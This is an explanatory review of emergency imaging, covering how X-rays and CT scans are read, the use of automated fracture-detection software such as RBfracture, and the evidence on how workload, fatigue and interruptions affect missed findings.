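# Workload, interruption and automated second readers in emergency imaging

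## How are emergency images read, and where does software come in?

Emergency imaging uses X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from many X-ray measurements) and other scans to diagnose people who arrive at hospital injured or suddenly ill. Typically, two people read each image. Someone on duty reads it straight away so that treatment can start, and a more expert reader reviews it hours or days later.

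Companies now sell software that analyses the same image as the clinician and reports suspected findings. Such software is called an automated second reader, even when it analyses the image first. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, cite a review of 882 AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had examined, 154 of them with uses in emergency medicine. One hope is that these products will perform more consistently than people. *The technologies*, a chapter of guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, suggests that they may help when clinicians are tired, distracted or working outside normal hours. One worry is that busy clinicians will rely on the software and examine images less carefully.

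### A wrist X-ray in the evening

Suppose a man falls on an outstretched hand and goes to an English emergency department at seven in the evening. NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* (2024) describes the usual route. A nurse, doctor or advanced clinical practitioner assesses him at triage and requests an X-ray. A diagnostic radiographer takes the images and, in some centres, adds a comment on what they show. The images go into the hospital's picture archive (PACS), where a clinician in the department opens them. That clinician may be a doctor, a physiotherapist or an emergency nurse practitioner, and may be new to the department. Many trainees spend only a couple of months in a given department, according to *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* (Lip, Novak and colleagues,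 2024). The clinician decides whether the wrist is broken, then puts it in a cast, refers the man to the fracture clinic or sends him home.

The formal report comes from a radiologist or a reporting radiographer (a radiographer with extra training in interpretation). NICE recommends that this report arrive before the patient leaves, which is called "hot reporting". Its experts say that many hospitals cannot manage this and that delays run from days to weeks. Hardy, Snaith and Scally (2013), in *The impact of immediate reporting on interpretive discrepancies and patient referral pathways*, timed the process in a randomised trial at five hospitals in the north of England. Under ordinary arrangements the report took 1.09 days on average, while patients spent a little over two hours in the department. So the man with the sore wrist has probably been at home for most of a day before his formal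 report is ready.

A discrepancy is a difference between the radiologist's opinion and the emergency clinician's. If the patient is then called back because the diagnosis has changed, that is a recall. Both depend on the radiologist's report being written and reaching the right person, and either step can fail. *Reducing risk in the emergency department* cites a review of one Queensland hospital where 238,453 emergency radiographs from 2011 to 2014 never received a radiologist's definitive report.

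### A CT scan at night

At two in the morning another patient comes in with a severe headache and has a CT scan of the head. This time the first reader is the on-call resident, a doctor still training in radiology (in Britain, a registrar). The emergency physician treats or discharges the patient based on the resident's report, and a senior radiologist checks the report in the morning. At the two Toronto departments in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, the senior radiologist corrects the overnight reports and tells the emergency physician about any misreading, by telephone if it is critical. British hospitals also send night-time scans to offsite reporters. *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT* describes how an onsite consultant may later write an addendum to a report from either a registrar or an offsite reporter.

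Some of these corrections are serious. *Management of Investigation Results in the Emergency Department* (2025), guidance from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, lists small bleeds around the brain and neck fractures as common examples of findings reported in addenda after the patient has left.

In both pathways, treatment follows the first reading, and a later reading can only correct it afterwards. In the trial by Hardy and colleagues, emergency clinicians who had to wait for the report missed 12 injuries, and seven of those patients needed an immediate recall. In the other group, a radiographer supplied the report within about five minutes, while the clinician was still deciding what to do. Those clinicians missed one injury and recalled nobody. The immediate reports changed decisions for individual patients, but the overall numbers discharged, admitted or referred to clinics did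 not differ significantly between the groups.

### Terms for the reader's situation

Both of these first readers have other work besides reading the image. *Workload* is the number and complexity of patients or images that a clinician must handle in a given time. It has been growing for radiologists on call. *Cognitive load* is the demand that current tasks place on attention and working memory. Two clinicians with equal workloads can have quite different cognitive loads if one is also trying to remember a drug dose. An *interruption* is an event that makes a clinician leave a task before it is finished, such as a phone call halfway through reading the wrist X-ray.

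*Scrutiny* is the care with which a reader searches and judges an image. Researchers can only measure it indirectly, through the reader's eye movements, the time spent or the findings missed. *Satisficing* is stopping a search once the answer seems good enough, before the search is complete. A clinician who spots a broken radius and closes the image without looking at the small bones next to it has satisficed, though this usually does no harm.

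Two further terms describe accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal cases that a reader calls abnormal, and *specificity* is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. Here are invented counts for 1,000 wrist X-rays, 300 of which show a fracture:

| | Fracture present | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader calls a fracture | 270 | 35 | 305 |
| Reader calls it normal | 30 | 665 | 695 |
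| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 270 out of 300, or 90%. Specificity is 665 out of 700, or 95%. The 30 missed fractures are 10% of the fractures but 3% of the X-rays. Either percentage could be called the "miss rate", and published figures often don't make clear which is meant.

### What discrepancy and recall rates measure

Hospitals do not usually have a table like that for their own patients, because nobody knows the true state of every wrist. Instead, they compare two readings and count the disagreements. Hardy and colleagues also investigated the disagreements, so their trial helps show what such a count contains.

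Where the report came later, the two readings differed on 67 of 849 examinations. Seven of these differences were due to terminology, or to the practice of treating a suspected fracture of the scaphoid (a small bone in the wrist) even when the X-ray looks normal. For the other 60, the researchers reviewed the images again, along with the patients' notes and later tests. The radiology report was wrong in 13 and the emergency clinician in 47. The clinician had diagnosed an injury that was not there in 35 of those 47 and missed a real one in 12. The same 849 examinations therefore give a discrepancy rate of 7.9%, an emergency error rate of 5.5%, a missed-injury rate of 1.4% and, with seven recalls, a recall rate of just under 1%.

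None of these figures includes an error that both readers made, since the trial took agreement as proof of correctness. For *Diagnostic errors in an accident and emergency department* (2001), Guly, a consultant in Plymouth, logged every diagnostic error that came to his notice over four years. He recorded 953 errors in 934 patients, and nearly 80% of the errors were missed fractures. The radiology report exposed the error in only 57% of the patients. Most of the rest were found in follow-up clinics, on the wards or when the patient came back. In 24 patients a radiologist had also missed the injury, at least in part, and this count includes only errors that someone eventually caught. As Guly points out, a fracture that both readers miss is discovered only if the patient seeks more help, and a person with a minor break may never do so.

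Many of the discrepancies that are found are harmless. In *Radiological review of accident and emergency radiographs*, Williams, Connelly and colleagues audited a year of X-rays. Trainee radiologists had flagged 684 actual or suspected errors by emergency staff, of which 351 were missed or strongly suspected fractures. None of the patients diagnosed late needed an operation, and Williams and colleagues judged that there were few errors for such a busy department and even fewer changes in management. NICE's experts also say that the subtle fractures people tend to miss often need no specific treatment, though exceptions include fractures of the hip, the scaphoid and the middle of the foot.

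Counting only recalls excludes much of the trivial disagreement between readers but distorts the count in other ways. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* covers 759 adults whom one large hospital recalled between 2013 and 2021 after a senior radiologist revised a resident's report on a CT or MRI scan. That is about two a week, in a hospital with more than 150,000 emergency cases a year. Patients who were still on a ward when the correction came through would not be counted. Doctors also recall a patient only if they think the change warrants a phone call, so the rate depends on how cautious the hospital's doctors are as well as on how well the scans were read.

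### The UK estimate of misdiagnosed fractures

British work on fracture-detection software now tends to start from an error rate of 3.7% to 8.7%, but two documents for SAMURAI-Fracture, a trial of such software in the Thames Valley, define that figure differently. In the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026), it is the share of suspected fractures that clinicians misdiagnose, which includes false alarms as well as misses. In the protocol, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* by Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026), it is the share of X-rays in which clinicians miss a fracture because they misinterpret the image.

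English emergency departments request about 2.1 million X-rays a year, according to Novak and colleagues. If the protocol's wording is right, clinicians would miss a fracture on between 78,000 and 183,000 of them. At the 1.4% rate that Hardy and colleagues found, the number would be about 30,000. Hardy and colleagues' rate for emergency errors of both kinds, 5.5%, does fall inside the range, which suggests that the registry's wording is better.

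Novak and colleagues cite three sources for the range: Guly's study, the trial by Hardy and colleagues, and a 2011 paper by Petinaux and colleagues on the accuracy of X-ray readings in the emergency department. Neither number appears in the results of Guly or of Hardy and colleagues. Guly's results could hardly include them, because he logged errors without counting the X-rays that his colleagues read correctly. The closest match in the paper by Hardy and colleagues is a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for discrepancies in earlier studies. The range that Novak and colleagues cite may come from the 2011 paper, or somebody may have combined several sources.

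Other estimates are similar and have the same problem with denominators. NICE gives missed or delayed diagnosis in "around 3% to 10% of cases", without saying whether a case is a fracture or an X-ray. Moonen, Mercelina and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic error in the Emergency Department*, found missed diagnoses in 1.39% of patients with minor trauma at a Belgian hospital, a lower figure whose denominator includes every such patient. A more exact estimate would depend on what is counted, but it seems safe to say that emergency clinicians get a few in every hundred suspected fractures wrong, and that false alarms make up a good part of those errors.

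### What the software receives and returns

Fracture software takes X-ray files from the picture archive and runs them through an algorithm that stays fixed between updates. NICE's product descriptions mention no other input, so the software has no information about where the patient's wrist hurt when the clinician pressed on it.

The SAMURAI-Fracture trial uses RBfracture, a program from the Danish company Radiobotics, which also funds the trial. RBfracture returns a copy of the X-ray with boxes around suspected findings, solid for high confidence and dashed for low. A red dot on a summary page shows that the program has detected something, and a note in the list of waiting images gives the same information. Other products return a number. For example, BraveCX, a chest X-ray program that Lip and colleagues describe, outputs the probability that an image is abnormal.

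A result of "no finding" means only that the program detected none of the lesions on its list. NICE's experts worry that this result could falsely reassure a clinician about something off the list, such as a cancer deposit in the bone or a collapsed lung at the edge of a shoulder X-ray. RBfracture also rejects poorly exposed images and body parts it does not support, and in those cases it gives the clinician no information about the bone. Nor can software that reads images prevent mistakes that happen because nobody took an X-ray, which was the main reason for the mistake for 125 of Guly's 934 patients.

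### Four places for the software

In *worklist triage* the software runs before anyone has looked at the images and moves suspicious ones up the queue. NICE's experts say that most centres report X-rays in order of arrival, so triage could get the man's wrist X-ray to a radiologist sooner, though it would not necessarily change what the emergency clinician sees at seven in the evening. In *concurrent reading* the clinician sees the software's boxes during the first look at the image. In *sequential reading* the clinician makes a judgement before seeing the boxes. In a *post-report check* the software compares the finished report with the image and flags only disagreements. For the night-time CT, the resident could get a query at half past two instead of a phone call from the senior in the morning.

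Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, use "second reader" strictly to mean software that the radiologist switches on after reading the scan. Emergency departments use the term more loosely. NICE expects clinicians to use fracture software as an aid while they interpret the X-ray, and in the SAMURAI-Fracture trial the software's boxes appear in the ordinary viewer alongside the original image. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to look at the unmarked image first, so software labelled a "second reader" easily becomes a concurrent reader. Gleeson and colleagues also fear that young radiologists on call will let the software read first and base their reports on its results, a use for which no product was licensed when they wrote.

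Novak and colleagues acknowledge the risk of automation bias, in which readers rely on an automated cue instead of their own search and so miss what the software misses or accept its errors. Their safeguard is the later report by a radiologist or radiographer, which they will also use as the standard for marking the emergency clinicians. But whoever writes that report can see the software's output too, and no independent panel will review disagreements. The trial will therefore count a clinician's reading as correct if the software misses a fracture and both the clinician and the report writer follow it.

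## Do busier shifts produce more missed findings?

Busier shifts probably do produce more missed findings, at least on CT scans. Radiologists miss more when they read these scans faster than usual, and they find less when they read many similar ones in a day. It is harder to establish whether an ordinary busy shift in an emergency department has the same effect, because busy hours also differ from quiet ones in who is working, how tired they are and how ill the patients are.

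### Growth in demand

Bruls and Kwee (2020), in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, counted the X-rays, ultrasounds and CT scans that a large Dutch hospital performed on evenings, nights, weekends and holidays in January of each year from 2006 to 2020. They converted the counts into relative value units, which reflect the time, complexity and resources an examination needs. An X-ray is worth 3 units, and the average CT scan in 2020 was worth about 21. The total rose roughly fourfold, from 6,187 units to 24,584, while the number of radiology staff on call did not increase.

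Much of that rise happened in one year. By January 2007 the total had reached 15,172 units, because the number of X-rays had more than doubled and the number of CT scans had nearly tripled. Bruls and Kwee do not explain the jump, which is so sudden that it may partly reflect a change in how the hospital stored its images. From 2007 to 2020 the total rose by 62%, which is still a lot of extra work for the same number of people. The number of examinations fell slightly, from 2,980 to 2,740, but CT scans rose from 323 to 817. The units do not cover telephone calls and conversations with other doctors, which would add to this work.

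Demand has grown elsewhere too. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) cites a 153% rise between 2004 and 2016 in CT use per 1,000 people on traditional Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In American children's emergency departments, the share of visits involving ultrasound, CT or MRI rose from 6.4% in 2009 to 8.7% in 2018. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) reports that emergency attendances in Australia have grown by about 6.9% a year since 2019.

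### Reading faster

Bruls and Kwee did not measure errors. Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues (2024) write in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* that doubling the examination rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%.

The experiment they cite was a pilot in which five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, at twice that speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 readings (10%) at normal speed to 16 in 60 (about 27%) at double speed, an increase of 17 percentage points, or 167% in relative terms. Neither figure is 25%, so Iannessi and colleagues may have mistaken the miss rate at the faster speed for the size of the increase.

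The experiment's great advantage is that the radiologists received their sets of scans at random, so the scans read quickly are unlikely to have been harder. But it was very small. With 60 readings at each speed, the counts are compatible with an increase of about 3 to 30 percentage points, and that range doesn't account for all the readings having come from five people. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object to generalising from pilots like this to all radiologists. The instruction to read everything at double speed is also artificial, since a radiologist on a busy night can hurry through the easy scans and slow down for a difficult one.

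Lazic instead started with reports that contained discrepancies and checked how long they had taken. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT scans with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes to report and comparison scans took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. These results do not contradict the pilot. The CT comparison involved only 27 examinations and the times varied widely, so it could easily have missed a difference of several minutes. Hard scans also take longer and are easier to get wrong, which could hide any harm from hurrying.

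The largest of these studies of reading pace concerns CT colonography, in which a radiologist searches a scan of the bowel for cancers and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, analysed 5,191 scans read by seven radiologists at two NHS hospitals. Endoscopy or surgery confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, and in 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later. The odds of a confirmed finding fell by 7% with each further scan, after adjustment for differences between radiologists and hospitals. The radiologists reported fewer polyps on later scans, but about 90% of the suspected polyps that doctors followed up turned out to be real, whatever the scan's place in the day.

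Haste was probably not the only reason detection fell. At one hospital, the average reading time for a normal scan fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 for the fifth or later. At the other, it stayed the same, yet Obaro and colleagues describe the fall in detection as consistent across both hospitals. Slower radiologists did find more polyps than faster ones, but that comparison included only seven people.

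Radiologists might have read the more suspicious scans first, although both hospitals normally read them in date order. The bigger problem is that the result may not fully apply to emergency work. Colonography is a long and repetitive search, and most scans are normal. Emergency readers have a more varied list, which may be less tedious but makes them switch between tasks more often.

### Busy days and busy shifts

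Iannessi and colleagues also repeat the claim that errors rise significantly when a radiologist reads more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. If this is right, many radiologists work at volumes where errors are more common. When Iannessi and colleagues surveyed 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% said they read more than 20 CT scans of all kinds in a four-hour session.

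The origin of the number 20 is unclear. The article that Iannessi and colleagues cite is a general discussion of how to set standards for radiological error. Its reference list includes a study that tested the effect of daily caseload, *Interpretation of abdominal CT* (Bechtold, Chen and colleagues, 1997). They examined the reports of 694 consecutive patients and found errors in 53 (7.6%). The error rate had no significant relation to the number of cases read that day. It varied much more between the five radiologists, from 3.6% to 16.1%. With only 53 faulty reports, the study could have missed a moderate effect of caseload, but it doesn't support a limit of 20.

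Ivanovic and colleagues found a clearer association among neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and spine. Shifts with a diagnostic error averaged 46.6 examinations, compared with 34.1 for shifts without one, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*. In most of the errors, the radiologist missed a finding rather than misinterpreted it.

This looks like strong evidence, but comparing shifts in this way exaggerates the effect of volume. A shift with 50 examinations offers more chances for a mistake than a shift with 30. Shifts that contain an error will therefore be busier on average even if radiologists read every image equally well. Suppose each examination has the same small chance of error. The average volume on shifts with an error is then approximately

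μ × (1 + CV²)

where μ is the average volume across all shifts, and CV is the coefficient of variation, or the standard deviation of shift volume divided by its average.

The CV would have to be about 60% to account for the whole 37% gap, and the neuroradiologists' shifts may not have varied that much. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a CV of 23% to 27% for emergency shifts at a Shanghai hospital. That much variation would make shifts with an error only about 7% busier. If the neuroradiologists' shifts varied to a similar degree, most of the gap remains unexplained, and volume or something that accompanies it did matter.

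The same caution applies to a Dutch study by Kasalak and colleagues, *could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors*. On days when radiologists made an error, their workload was 21% above their own average. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between people. But a heavier day still contains more chances to err, and under the formula, that alone would account for the entire 21% if daily workload had a CV of about 46%. Kasalak and colleagues found no significant increase in errors towards the end of the working day, so the result is hard to attribute to tiredness alone.

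### Night work and long shifts

Other studies have found that errors increase as a shift goes on. Patel and colleagues examined 10,090 body CT scans read by 32 fellows, who are radiologists in advanced training. They counted a discrepancy as an error if it affected the patient's later care. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports error rates of 2% by day and 3% at night, and 69% of the fellows did worse at night. For the scans reviewed by specialists in abdominal imaging, *Radiologists make more errors when interpreting CT studies at night* (Fischer, 2020) reports 44 errors in 2,164 daytime scans and 226 in 7,446 nighttime scans. These counts give the same rates, a difference of about one error per hundred scans.

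The difference between day and night is less clear when each shift is split in half. The rates were 1.1% in the morning and 2.6% in the afternoon, then 2.5% in the evening and 3.7% after midnight. The rate rose in the second half of both shifts, and the fellows were no more accurate in the afternoon than in the evening. Tiredness could produce this pattern, but so could a growing queue or a different mix of patients.

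Aquino and colleagues summarise several larger studies. In one by Hanna and colleagues, covering 2.9 million examinations, errors happened on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. Their summary does not give the average for examinations without errors, so it is hard to judge how unusual nine hours is. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, the rate of major discrepancies for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. That difference was statistically significant but amounts to one extra discrepancy in 10,000 examinations. The difference was larger for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, with rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight.

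Sammer and colleagues found a different pattern among paediatric radiologists. They measured the rate of "learning opportunities", cases that a department discusses so that its radiologists can learn from them. The rate was highest between five and ten in the evening and lowest from ten at night to seven in the morning, even though radiologists on the night shift read the most examinations per hour. Volume alone therefore does not explain the differences between shifts.

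Another experiment by Hanna and colleagues tested fatigue more directly. Radiologists read 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with fractures, after a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift they were less accurate, their eyes took longer to reach the fractures, and they spent an average of 35.9 seconds on each case, compared with 24.8 after the day shift. They read the same number of X-rays both times, so the size of the task could not explain the difference. Longer reading times also don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny, since the tired radiologists were both slower and less accurate.

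### What emergency departments have found

At the Shanghai hospital, Wu and colleagues checked how often senior radiologists corrected emergency reports by junior ones. They had 8,338 reports from 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts. The juniors handled 26.12 reports an hour by day and 20.22 at night. Seniors made corrections that could affect patient care, or that might be controversial, in 25.09% of the daytime reports and 21.91% of the night-time ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Splitting each shift into an early and a late part gives a more informative picture:

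| Period | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift, 08:00–10:59 | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day shift, 11:00–15:59 | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night shift, 20:00–01:59 | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night shift, 02:00–07:59 | 10.3 | 19.0% |

Within each shift, the correction rate fell when the pace slowed, even though the juniors had been working longer. This is consistent with volume mattering more than fatigue. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because the early parts of the two shifts were equally busy and had quite different correction rates. Late at night, when the pace dropped by two-thirds, the correction rate fell by only about four percentage points.

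Wu and colleagues suggest that there may be fewer interruptions at night, and that juniors may improve during a shift as they get feedback. They also raise the possibility that seniors get tired too and correct less, in which case a falling correction rate could mean that both readers are missing more. Their closing summary describes correction rates as significantly lower at night "despite higher workloads", but their test found no significant difference. Night shifts produced slightly more reports in total because they lasted 12 hours instead of eight, but fewer per hour.

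Seniors corrected about 8% of one junior's reports and 55% of another's. The results for a particular hour may therefore depend more on who was on duty than on how many images arrived.

Brown and colleagues looked for a connection between workload and the accuracy of the comments that radiographers at Logan Hospital in Queensland add to emergency X-rays. They used a year's 45,373 X-ray examinations to calculate the average number for each hour of the day, and compared 1,152 comments with the radiologists' reports. They found no significant linear relationship between workload and accuracy (p = 0.136), but accuracy was always below 85% in hours that averaged more than seven examinations.

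That apparent threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure of accuracy counts a missing or unsure comment against the radiographers. Adding up the hourly counts gives a better idea of how many abnormalities they missed. They correctly described a similar share on every shift, about 75% overnight, 76% by day and 74% in the evening. The hospital usually had one radiographer on duty overnight, two by day and three in the evening. The workload rose by slightly less than half from night to day, and again from day to evening, so the quietest shift probably had the most work per radiographer. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when one person has more to read.

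*Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* (York, Jenkins and Ireland, 2019) compared emergency doctors' readings of 2,947 ankle X-rays in Glasgow with a later review by a consultant radiologist and an orthopaedic surgeon. The two readings differed in 5.6% of cases. Between 8 p.m. and midnight there were 29 minor discrepancies, when an even spread would have given 15. After midnight there were 18 major discrepancies against an expected 12, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). More than half of the minor discrepancies were false alarms, so they do not all reflect poor searching.

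York and colleagues thought it plausible that a lighter workload at night caused the extra discrepancies. They inferred the lighter workload from the smaller number of ankle X-rays that came in outside normal hours. But departments also have fewer doctors at night, so each doctor may have been just as busy. None of the studies here, including theirs, recorded how many patients an emergency clinician was looking after while reading an image. York and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of their original 6,886 X-rays because nobody had properly recorded whether the readings agreed.

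The most recent study, *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026), found no effect of the hour. It reviewed 993 CT and MRI examinations from 21 nights at a Nottingham hospital. The consultant disagreed with the resident on 144 of them (14.5%), and 56 of those disagreements (5.6% of all examinations) could have changed the patient's treatment. Four-fifths of these 56 were findings the resident had not mentioned.

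The residents reported 135 examinations between eleven and midnight, more than in any other hour, but the discrepancy rate was 14.8%, almost exactly the average. Discrepancy rates did not differ significantly between hours or between grades of resident. With only 144 discrepancies spread over 13 hours, however, the study could detect only a large effect. Dean and colleagues did not measure workload or interruptions directly, and an hour with many examinations might have had more residents or simpler scans.

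### Separating workload from everything else

In the Nottingham figures, consultants disagreed with 21.6% of the reports on the chest, abdomen and pelvis but only 5.4% of those on blood vessels, so an hour with more abdominal scans will tend to have more discrepancies at any pace. Experience causes a similar problem. Dean and colleagues suspect that senior residents take on more of the complex examinations, which would hide any advantage in skill.

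Fatigue can exaggerate or conceal the effect of volume, depending on when the work arrives. In Shanghai the busiest hours came early in the shift, when readers were fresh, so the two effects would have tended to offset each other. In a hospital where the queue builds up towards the end of the shift, the effects would add up, and a researcher who looked only at volume would attribute both to volume.

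A better study would compare the same reader at the same point in the shift on busier and quieter days, and record how many readers were on duty and the type of each scan. Better still, the hospital could vary the workload by sending an extra reader to take part of the queue on randomly chosen nights, which would be easier to defend than deliberately overloading residents. Independent experts would then re-read a sample of the images without knowing which nights had extra help. The sample would have to include cases where the first two readers agreed, in case both had missed the same thing.

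Such a trial would need about 5,300 examinations on nights with extra help and the same number on ordinary nights to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 3% to 4%. It would need more to allow for differences between readers. At Nottingham's rate of about 47 examinations a night, the trial would take at least 220 nights.

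## What does an interruption do to the reading of an image?

An interruption usually makes a reader take longer over an image. It may also make subtle abnormalities easier to miss, but the studies of this are small and disagree. Interruptions also make busy and quiet shifts harder to compare, because a department with more patients often has more people interrupting with questions.

### Interruption rates

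Published interruption rates for emergency physicians differ by a factor of nearly three. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* (Heng, 2014) cites three studies with between 9.7 and 11.1 interruptions an hour, and a study of handovers in which interruptions were further apart. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports lower rates from studies by Friedman and colleagues in Toronto and Westbrook and colleagues in Australia. The lowest rate comes from *Emergency department physicians’ distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow*, whose observers counted 368 interruptions. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (Drew, Williams and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies of radiologists working ordinary hours, one with an interruption every 4 minutes and the other with one every 12.1 minutes.

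Some of these figures are hourly rates and others are gaps in minutes, so it helps to convert them:

| Clinicians | Published figure | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians, three studies cited by Heng | 9.7 to 11.1 an hour | 9.7 to 11.1 |
| Emergency physicians, handover study | One every 9 minutes | 6.7 |
| Emergency residents, handover study | One every 14 minutes | 4.3 |
| Emergency doctors, Australia | 6.6 an hour | 6.6 |
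| Emergency physicians, Toronto | One every 13.8 minutes | 4.3 |
| Emergency physicians, 368 interruptions | 4.0 an hour | 4.0 |
| Radiologists by day, lower estimate | One every 12.1 minutes | 5.0 |
| Radiologists by day, higher estimate | One every 4 minutes | 15.0 |

Part of the spread probably comes from what the observers counted. Westbrook and colleagues recorded an interruption only if the doctor stopped the task. They recorded answering a question while still writing a prescription as multitasking. Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, describe a rate of 11.15 an hour, apparently one of Heng's three, as a count of irrelevant communications. That count could include remarks that didn't make anyone stop work. The Australian figure of 6.6 is therefore the best match for interruptions that stop a task, though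 it covers only weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

The Australian study is also the source of the widely repeated finding that emergency clinicians do not return to 18.5% of interrupted tasks. *The Impact of Interruptions on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Wynn et al., 2018) cites it as one of the harms of interruption. Observers followed 40 doctors for 210 hours. Interruptions made the doctors leave 881 tasks, and they did not return to 163 of them before the observer left. Those 163 were about 2% of all the tasks the doctors started. Observation sessions averaged about an hour and a half, so some doctors may have returned later. The figure also covers tasks of every kind, so it does not show how often doctors abandon an X-ray when someone interrupts them.

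None of these studies measured how often emergency clinicians are interrupted while looking at an image, but we can make a rough estimate. If interruptions arrive at random 6.6 times an hour, a clinician who looks at a wrist X-ray for one minute has about a 10% chance of being interrupted. For a radiologist who is interrupted five times an hour and spends ten minutes on a CT scan, the chance is about 56%. The emergency clinician will usually finish looking at the X-ray without interruption, and is more likely to be interrupted afterwards, between seeing the fracture and acting on it.

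At night, many interruptions are telephone calls. AuntMinnie's *On-call radiologists face many daily interruptions* describes a study in which Yu and colleagues in San Francisco logged 10,378 on-call calls over 13 weeks. A typical 12-hour night had 72 calls, which took 108 minutes, or 15% of the shift.

Drew and colleagues write that radiologists *receive* 72 calls a night, and Williams and Drew (2017) make the same claim in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*. This cannot be right if each night had one such shift. Over 91 nights, 72 calls a night would come to 6,552, but only about 5,700 calls, 55% of all those logged, were incoming. If the same share applied at night, the radiologist received about 40 calls, or one every 18 minutes, and made the other 32. Outgoing calls take time too, but a radiologist can often finish reading a scan before making one.

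Emergency physicians also multitask. Augenstein, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians*, shadowed doctors at a large German hospital in two studies and found that they spent 18.7% of their time multitasking in one and 13.0% in the other. Doctors who multitasked more reported more stress in the first study and a better grasp of what was going on around them in the second. The doctors rated both outcomes themselves, and a doctor who feels in control of the department can still miss a fracture.

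According to Heng, psychologists think that people who seem to multitask are switching quickly between tasks, at least when both tasks need thought. A doctor can stitch a wound while answering a colleague because stitching has become automatic. Searching an X-ray for an unfamiliar injury probably isn't automatic, so a doctor who talks while looking at the screen may not be searching the image.

### Losing one's place

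When the telephone rings, the reader stops with only part of the image searched. To resume efficiently, they have to remember which regions they have covered, what looked suspicious and what they meant to check next. Williams and Drew draw on Altmann and Trafton's psychological theory of memory for goals. According to this theory, a suspended task stays easy to recall if the person can rehearse it, and reminders in the surroundings help. Competing information makes recall harder. A caller who asks about another patient's scan prevents rehearsal and adds competing information.

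After an interruption, the reader may forget having searched a region and search it again, which takes extra time. They may also wrongly believe they have already searched a region, skip it, and miss any abnormality there.

People recover well from very short gaps in a search. Cambronero-Delgadillo, Nachtnebel and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in *Interruption in visual search* (2024), several of which used displays that repeatedly vanished for about a second. People usually resumed these searches faster than they could begin a new one. But Williams and Drew cite evidence that a second search task can disrupt memory of the first after only a few seconds.

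Williams and Drew tested a longer gap by asking 26 students without medical training to search chest CT scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had added 2 to 11 nodules to each scan. In half of the scans, the students had to stop after 30 to 60 seconds and judge whether ten simple sums were true or false, which took about 38 seconds. Excluding the time spent on the sums, they searched the interrupted scans for 197 seconds on average and the others for 183, a difference of 8%. They missed 1.82 nodules per interrupted scan and 1.89 per uninterrupted one, so accuracy did not fall.

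An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Their first look after the sums landed in the same quarter of the lung as their last look before the sums only 23.1% of the time, about what chance would produce. For the next 30 seconds, 45% of their looks fell on places they had already viewed, compared with 41% at the same point in uninterrupted scans. After that the difference disappeared.

Williams and Drew conclude that searching the same places again caused the delay, but the repetition they measured seems too small to explain all of it. An extra four percentage points over 30 seconds is little more than one second of looking, and the average delay was 14 seconds. Students who repeated more of their search lost more time, so losing their place probably contributed. They may also have needed time to get their bearings, or searched more cautiously afterwards. The test of where they resumed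 is also fairly crude, because the first look may have landed wherever the sums had just been. There was no sign that students skipped more of the lung after an interruption, since they covered 42% of it in interrupted scans and 40% in the others.

In a second experiment with 27 students, interrupted searches took 13% longer. Excluding one extreme participant made the increase smaller and no longer statistically significant. Harder sums kept the students away from the search for 66 seconds instead of 41 but did not delay it any further. This suggests that people lose their place early in an interruption, and that a long call may make them forget little more than a short one does.

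### Telephone calls and discrepancies

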